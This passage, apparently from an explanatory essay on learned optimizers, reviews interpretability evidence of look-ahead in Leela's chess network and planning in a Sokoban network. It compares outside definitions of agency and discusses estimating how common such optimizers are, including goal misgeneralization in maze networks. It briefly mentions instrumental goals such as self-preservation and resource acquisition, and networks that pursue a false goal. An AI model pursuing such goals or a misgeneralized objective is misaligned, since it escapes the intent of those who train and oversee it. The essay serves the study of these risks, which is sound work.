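To find out what Leela's network does during a game, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the engine's tree search and looked inside the network (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller, weaker version didn't. Rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve these. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

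The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues slightly changed a position, such as by adding a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed version into the original. If the network became less likely to choose the correct first move, the original activations for that square must have held information the network needed.

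The square where the piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the square with the altered piece and the square where the first move lands, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

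Jenner and colleagues also found a component in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They set the number that controls this connection to zero and left about 1.5 million similar numbers unchanged. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

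For a third test they used a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a network with random weights, so the probe couldn't have been solving the puzzles itself.

The evidence for look-ahead is strong because the researchers changed the activations as well as reading them. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would, or only looks ahead along one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network does consider several sequences of moves, which is closer to a search. It also processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead behaviour varies greatly between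 positions. The internal-search definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and these experiments don't identify the score that the network would use to compare its options.

### Solutions that never reach the board

Internal look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's chess network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an earlier layer had the correct solution but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

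Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on these puzzles and got similar results, although changing the activations had somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the correct continuation, but its last layers were biased towards safer moves. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of them the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

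The late layers generally improve play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the Elo rating rose from about 1,100 after layer 11 to about 2,270 for the full network. But in forgotten puzzles, the late layers keep a successful look-ahead from showing in the final move. Someone who saw only the moves would reasonably conclude that the network hadn't found the checkmate. The program that deletes its answers was an invented extreme case, but this ordinary trained network does something similar in thousands of positions.

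### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence for planning is more complete in Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a "model-free" network, which learned to play through rewards alone and was given no model of the game and no planning procedure. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and its plans influence its actions.

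Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would represent plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the activations for that square and had just 160 parameters. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

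These routes also changed in ways that suggest a search. Several grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, a standard planning method. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

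They then tested whether the plans control behaviour. They built levels where the network normally takes a short route instead of a long one, and altered its activations to represent the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
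| The same, with random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved when the network had more time before its first move. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour grew more accurate during the wait. The network began to solve more levels with extra thinking time at about the stage of training when these representations formed. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other game and in one other type of network, but left open whether networks learn to plan in general.

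### Could an outside measure have found the planners?

No behavioural test could distinguish a planner from a system that copied its behaviour perfectly, but most networks that don't plan would behave differently from one that does. They might fail on unusual levels or gain nothing from extra computing time. Researchers can look for such signs without examining a network's internals, and years earlier they had found some in this kind of Sokoban network, which played very well and improved when given more time to compute. Bush and colleagues did not consider this enough to show that it planned, because a complicated set of learned rules might have produced the same behaviour.

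The three definitions don't use these clues. A network with excellent rules of thumb would have a higher MEG for solving the level than a poor planner. Orseau and colleagues' test could classify either network as an agent. Retraining could change either network's policy, but if the weights stay fixed, Kenton and colleagues' test may detect no change in either.

An outside measure would be more misleading for Leela's forgotten puzzles, because each wrong move lowers the network's MEG for winning even though its look-ahead worked. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if they then spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that examining a system's internals could have advantages here.

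Inspecting a network's internals also has limits. Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance how the network would represent its plans, and Jenner and colleagues needed puzzles with a known best line. If they had found nothing, the networks might still have been planning in a form the probes couldn't detect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may also have learned to look ahead or search, because it is similar to Leela's in design and strength, but they didn't test this.

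### The cases side by side

The table shows how each definition classifies these cases and the rock in the pipe. Nobody has run the three outside tests on these systems, so the classifications under those tests are inferences from the definitions. A dagger (†) marks a classification that depends on the chosen frame, such as the prior, the system's boundary, the target variables or the range of situations. In the MEG column, the assumed target is the outcome named there.

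| Case | Internal search? | Orseau and colleagues: agent? | Kenton and colleagues: agent? | MacDermott and colleagues: MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that fits a pipe | No | Yes or undecided, depending on the list of goals † | No | High for blocking one pipe, low over many † |
| Lookup table that plays chess well | No | Probably † | Only together with its maker † | High for winning |
| Program that searches and deletes its answers | Yes | No | No, unless the graph includes its answers † | Zero, unless the quality of its answers is the target † |
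| AlphaGo's policy network and the searchless chess transformer | Unknown | Probably † | Only together with their training † | High for winning |
| Leela's network without tree search | Partly: it looks ahead and seems to consider several lines | Probably † | Only together with its training † | High for winning, but lower on forgotten puzzles |
| Sokoban network | Probably | Probably † | Only together with its training † | High for solving levels |
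| Tree | None known | Depends on the prior † | Only together with its evolution † | Above zero for getting light † |

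## Can an outside definition say how common learned optimizers are?

To say how common a property is, we need a defined population and a way to test its members for the property. We can estimate what share of a country's adults are taller than 1.85 metres, for example, by measuring a random sample. The share of trained networks that are learned optimizers is much harder to estimate. There is no register of trained networks to sample from, so someone has to decide which networks count and how likely each is to be sampled. The internal-search definition also has no agreed test. Outside definitions offer tests that work on small problems, so one might hope to use them to estimate the frequency.

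The usual argument that learned optimizers will be common is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short internal search procedure can replace a long list of instructions. In Hubinger and colleagues' example of a long maze, listing every turn takes more information than a general procedure for finding paths, so training that strongly favours short programs might find the procedure even if it only ever uses one maze. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the argument and adds that encoding a policy directly would take exponentially more parameters as environments become more varied. But Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on running time to work against search, so we can't tell from the argument how often training produces it. The argument is also about internal search, which outside definitions don't test for. A network can have a high MEG without searching if it plays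 well by rules of thumb, and it can also search and have a low MEG.

### Does the count include the training?

Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning "in general, won't be an agent" under their definition, because its weights are fixed. If its actions began to have different effects, it would behave as before. The policy counts as an agent only together with the training process that produced it, just as the thermostat counts as one only together with its designers.

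Suppose a laboratory trains 100 networks by reinforcement learning and asks how many of them are agents. If it considers each network without its training, the answer is probably none. If it considers each network together with its training, the answer is 100. If a single training process produced all of them, one could argue that there is only one agent. People can give different answers and still agree about how every network behaves.

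The wider boundary also includes systems that few people would call agents. In their actor-critic example, Kenton and colleagues treat the critic as an agent, although it is trained only to predict rewards accurately. By the same reasoning, an image classifier together with its training is an agent, because training would produce a different classifier if engineers changed which labels earned a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues, however, say that image classifiers are generally not optimizers. The learning algorithm adapts in this case, and nobody doubted that this base optimizer was an optimizer.

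The narrower boundary has the opposite problem. The Sokoban network probably plans its moves, but its weights are fixed, so if pushes began to move boxes in the opposite direction, it would probably go on making the same pushes. A count of fixed networks would therefore leave it out, even though it is one of the best candidates for a learned optimizer found so far.

Kenton and colleagues defend including the creation process on the grounds that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This explains well why a thermostat keeps a room warm. But people who worry about learned optimizers want to know what a network will do after training, in situations its training didn't cover. The learning algorithm is no longer correcting the network at that point, so the narrower boundary fits their question better, even though almost no networks pass the test.

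### Networks that adapt without retraining

The phrase "in general" leaves room for exceptions. One possible exception is a *meta-trained* network, which is trained on many versions of a task so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. It stores what it learns about the new version in its activations. Hubinger and colleagues cite research in which recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, learned to run optimization algorithms.

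Suppose a network can press two buttons, one of which opens a door with food behind it. The working button changes from one episode to the next, and each episode lasts ten presses. The network starts with the left button, repeats any press that produced food, and switches after any press that didn't. If an experimenter swaps the buttons, the network still gets food at least nine times out of ten.

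Whether the network's policy changed depends on what we call a policy. If the policy is a rule applied to all the network's inputs so far in the episode, it stayed the same after the swap. If each press is a separate round, and the policy is whichever button the network currently tends to press, it changed after the first failure. Kenton and colleagues' method lets the modeller choose the length of a round and so get either answer.

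Their algorithm would probably reject this network anyway. If the experimenter disconnects the buttons, so that the door opens at random, the network still switches after every press that brings no food. Its behaviour therefore depends on how often there is food behind the door, even though its presses no longer affect anything. It fails the second cutting test for the same reason as the mouse that kept turning right out of habit. A network that detected the disconnection and then always pressed the left button could pass. Neither network would need an internal search, since "repeat what worked and change what didn't" is a pair of reflexes.

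Language models can also adapt when an experimenter tells them that an action now has a different effect. A model that compensates adapts much as an informed person would, though only its prompt has changed.

We then have to decide whether the prompt is part of the policy. If a developer announces the change at the start of every conversation, it seems natural to treat the announcement as a lasting change to the mechanism, but if one user mentions the change once, the mention looks more like an ordinary input. The same network could therefore count as an agent in one product and not in another.

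Following instructions is weaker evidence of agency than compensating for a changed effect. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed policies that steer a robot through a U-shaped maze and receive a direction to help them reach the goal. Across three policies, 42 pairs of start and goal, and four initial headings, the robot reached the goal 45.8 per cent of the time. Reversing the direction cut the success rate to 0.2 per cent, or one success in 504 attempts if each combination ran once.

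The policies use the direction they receive. But the researchers changed only this input and kept the effects of the robot's thrust and turning the same. To test for agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense, they would have to reverse those effects and give the policies a chance to detect the change. A network might compensate for some such changes but not others, or only after many attempts. A yes-or-no count would hide these differences, so reporting which changes each network handles and how much information it needs would be more useful.

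### Counting the mouse's policies

MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy's behaviour. We can calculate it for a fixed policy without knowing whether retraining would change that policy. In a small enough problem, we can calculate it for every possible policy and count how many score highly.

The mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and has four deterministic policies. The table shows the MEG of each policy for two choices of target variables, using the best utility function over those targets.

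| Policy | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Targets: where the cheese is and whether it gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Go towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Go away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0.69 |

With the first choice, two of the four policies get the maximum score. If we allow only utility functions that favour getting the cheese, and use the signed version of MEG, only one policy does. With the second choice, all four do. For example, "always go left" is the only optimal policy for a mouse that wants the cheese when the cheese is on the left and wants to avoid it when it is on the right.

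That preference is odd, but MacDermott and colleagues have a good reason to allow inputs among the targets, since some agents act on instructions. For the mouse, however, adding the input to the targets gives every deterministic policy the highest possible score.

The gap widens as the number of situations grows. Suppose there are n equally likely situations, and in each one exactly one of two actions gets the cheese. There are 2ⁿ deterministic policies. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, two of them reach the maximum, one by always succeeding and the other by always failing. For n = 10, that is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 per cent. If the targets also include the situation, every policy reaches the maximum, however large n is.

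The answer also depends on how high a score we require. The next table covers all 1,024 policies for n = 10, with only the cheese as the target.

| Situations in which the mouse gets the cheese | MEG | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| 9 or 1 | 0.37 | 2.0% |
| 8 or 2 | 0.19 | 8.8% |
| 7 or 3 | 0.08 | 23.4% |
| 6 or 4 | 0.02 | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 24.6% |

The share of policies that count as goal-directed depends on the score required. It is 0.2 per cent if a policy must reach the maximum, 11 per cent if it must score at least 0.19 (the score of the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time), and 75 per cent if any score above zero is enough.

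All these figures give every deterministic policy equal weight, and a different population of policies would give different figures. The sampling methods in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* show how large the difference can be. Picking actions at random gives the 0.2 per cent above. If we instead assign random rewards to getting and missing the cheese and then find the best policy, we always get either the policy that always succeeds or the one that always fails, so the share is 100 per cent, even though the property and the target are the same.

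### What training selects

Engineers reward success, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to succeed more often. If they reward the mouse for getting cheese, successful training leads to the one policy in 1,024 that always gets it, or to something close. Because training doesn't choose policies at random, we can infer almost nothing about how often it finds this policy from how rare the policy is among all possible ones.

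Training also makes a high MEG for the reward unsurprising. The mouse's MEG for getting cheese depends only on how often it succeeds, so a mouse trained to get the cheese 95 per cent of the time scores 0.49, whatever its internal algorithm. If we call a run successful when the mouse reaches that level, then every successful run has an MEG of at least 0.49. We could report that 100 per cent of successful networks are goal-directed towards the reward, but this would only restate how we chose them. (On a task so easy that random actions usually succeed, even successful networks would have low scores.)

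A lookup table, a set of rules and a planner would all get the same score if they succeeded equally often, so how often a system succeeds is weak evidence about whether it uses search. It is also weak evidence about what a network would pursue in other settings. In the mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so a network that goes to the corner and one that goes to the cheese earn nearly the same reward.

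Suppose the reward for each level is at most 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. A network that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the average reward. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this one. The paper proves a general version of this result, which it describes as characterizing "the possibility of goal misgeneralization". It doesn't model which near-optimal policies training is more likely to produce, so the theorem doesn't show how often goal misgeneralization happens.

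In the paper's experiments, the result depended strongly on the training. With standard training, networks generally kept going to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, having it elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels was enough to make them follow the cheese. Methods that replay levels where the network falls far short of the best possible reward also worked at 1 per cent in the corner game. Counting the possible policies would not have predicted any of these thresholds.

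The way networks generalize is another reason to distrust such counts. Suppose a network is trained on ten of the 20 yes-or-no questions it has to answer. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one gets them all right. If training chose among these at random, networks would get about half of new questions right on average. In practice they often do much better. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, even when engineers add no penalty for complexity.

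One could try to improve the count by using the network's weights instead of its policies. Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and some behaviours take up far more of the space of possible weights than others. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes an algorithm that estimates the size of the region around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. If size is measured using the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights, the result is the probability that a randomly initialized network would already behave like the trained one. The paper tries this on Pythia 31M, a small language model.

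This estimate has a clear property, behaving like one particular network, and a clear population, untrained networks. According to a long-standing hypothesis, larger regions of this kind contain networks that generalize better, which would help explain why training often finds them. But to find out how common agents are among trained networks, someone would have to identify every region that contains agents and then measure how often training ends in each.

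### An estimate of the frequency of agency

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) tries to estimate the frequency directly. The preprint concludes that agents are extremely rare among possible functions and that large models are still likely to become agents during training, but neither conclusion follows from its calculations.

Kapelko describes an ideal agent whose loss function has three terms. The first represents curiosity and depends on the agent's prediction errors. The second represents *empowerment*, or how much control the agent's actions give it over its future states. The third represents the goals of any inner optimizers. A function counts as agentic if it stays within a small distance ε of the ideal function at every input.

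If there are n inputs and each output lies between 0 and M, an agentic function has to stay within a band of width 2ε at every input. The share of functions that do so is

(2ε/M)ⁿ

For example, if M is 1, ε is 0.01 and n is 10, the share is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. This calculation doesn't involve curiosity, empowerment or agency, so the share is the same if we replace the ideal agent with a function that always outputs 0.5. The formula holds for a small neighbourhood of any fixed function, apart from a correction when outputs are close to 0 or M, so we can't use it to determine whether agents are rarer than anything else. Kapelko partly concedes this by attributing the result more to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

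The preprint then sets ε to 10⁻³⁶⁰. This number comes from a mathematical bound on how many weights a network needs to approximate a function with a given accuracy. For a network with 20 layers and 10¹⁰ weights, Kapelko solves

ε^(−1/36) = 10¹⁰

The solution is the best accuracy that the bound doesn't rule out, and a real network may be far less accurate. It also has no clear connection to how closely a system must resemble an ideal agent to count as one. A 64-bit floating-point number can't represent a positive value that small. Rounding errors alone would usually disqualify a faithful copy of the ideal agent running on a normal computer.

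Kapelko argues that agency is likely to emerge because training should reach agentic functions quickly. Kapelko says that the agency function is smooth and convex, meaning roughly that it curves like a bowl and has no sudden jumps. For such functions, if the solution has only a few non-zero elements, the number of steps some algorithms need grows only logarithmically with the number of dimensions.

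These results describe how fast an algorithm can minimize a function it is given. Training a language model minimizes its errors in predicting text, and Kapelko doesn't show that this also minimizes the agency function. The function x² is smooth and convex too, but that is no reason to expect networks to compute it. Kapelko argues that the agency function is smooth but only asserts that it is convex. Training changes a network's weights, and even a loss that is convex in a deep network's outputs is generally not convex in its weights.

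Kapelko's preprint contains no training experiment. The empirical evidence mentioned in the abstract is a table that assigns six common instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, to curiosity, empowerment or both. Kapelko also proposes measuring how far a system is from the ideal agent by comparing the reward functions that would explain each one's behaviour. Researchers could in principle use such a measure to compare trained networks, but Kapelko doesn't calculate it for any.

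### Frequencies that researchers could measure

Outside definitions can help researchers measure how often a training method produces a certain kind of behaviour. For example, a team could train 300 networks from different random starting weights on the same distribution of mazes, with the cheese in the corner 99 per cent of the time. They would then fix the weights and test every network on the same new mazes, with the cheese away from the corner, and report the share of networks that go to the corner before the cheese in at least nine mazes out of ten. Another team could repeat the experiment and expect a similar number.

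The team would have to state that its test covers the network but not its training, considers only the corner and the cheese as targets, and intervenes only by moving the cheese. A network that passes might still fail if someone reversed the controls or moved the walls.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes close to this kind of study. It states the intended goal, the false goal and the change in the mazes, and trains several networks under each condition. But its main results are average rewards over these networks, not shares of networks. The difference matters to someone who deploys a single network. If success earns a reward of 1, an average of 0.5 could mean that every network gets the cheese half the time, or that half of the networks always get it and the others never do.

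The paper also shows why a yes-or-no property can be too crude. For each training condition in the corner game, it maps the success of one of eight trained networks across 122 cheese positions. Networks trained with better methods, or with more examples of misplaced cheese, succeeded at a larger share of the positions. Whether a network "goes for the cheese" therefore depends on which positions the researchers include and how many failures they allow.

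Eight networks are too few to detect a rare property. If none of eight independently trained networks shows it, the true frequency could still be as high as 31 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If none of 300 shows it, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. That many training runs are practical for small maze networks but extremely expensive for large models.

Testing one trained model many times doesn't show how often training a similar model from scratch would give the same result. The accuracy figures in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, are frequencies across situations for one model, so testing it on a thousand more grids would only make those figures more precise.

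Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian test starts from even odds that a system is an agent, so a record that favours an agent by three to one gives a probability of 0.75. If only 1 per cent of the population were agents, the correct probability would be about 0.03. Averaging the test's results over many networks would therefore build the assumption of 50 per cent into the answer. Researchers could instead find the share of agents that makes the whole collection of records most probable. That estimate would still depend on their lists of goals and devices.

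A frequency measured for one kind of training may also not hold for another. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this for internal search with a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of "optimization power", which it can spend on tuning responses to N different situations or on finding a learned search. If finding a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, each situation gets

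(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and finding each bit of search takes ten bits. With 5 situations, tuning alone provides 200 bits for each and search alone provides 100, so tuning is better. With 20 situations, tuning provides only 50 bits for each and search still provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but if it is roughly right, learned search could be rare in networks trained on a few similar mazes and common in networks trained on very varied tasks. Researchers can most easily train hundreds of networks on simple tasks, but the worry about learned optimizers mainly concerns large models trained on varied ones.
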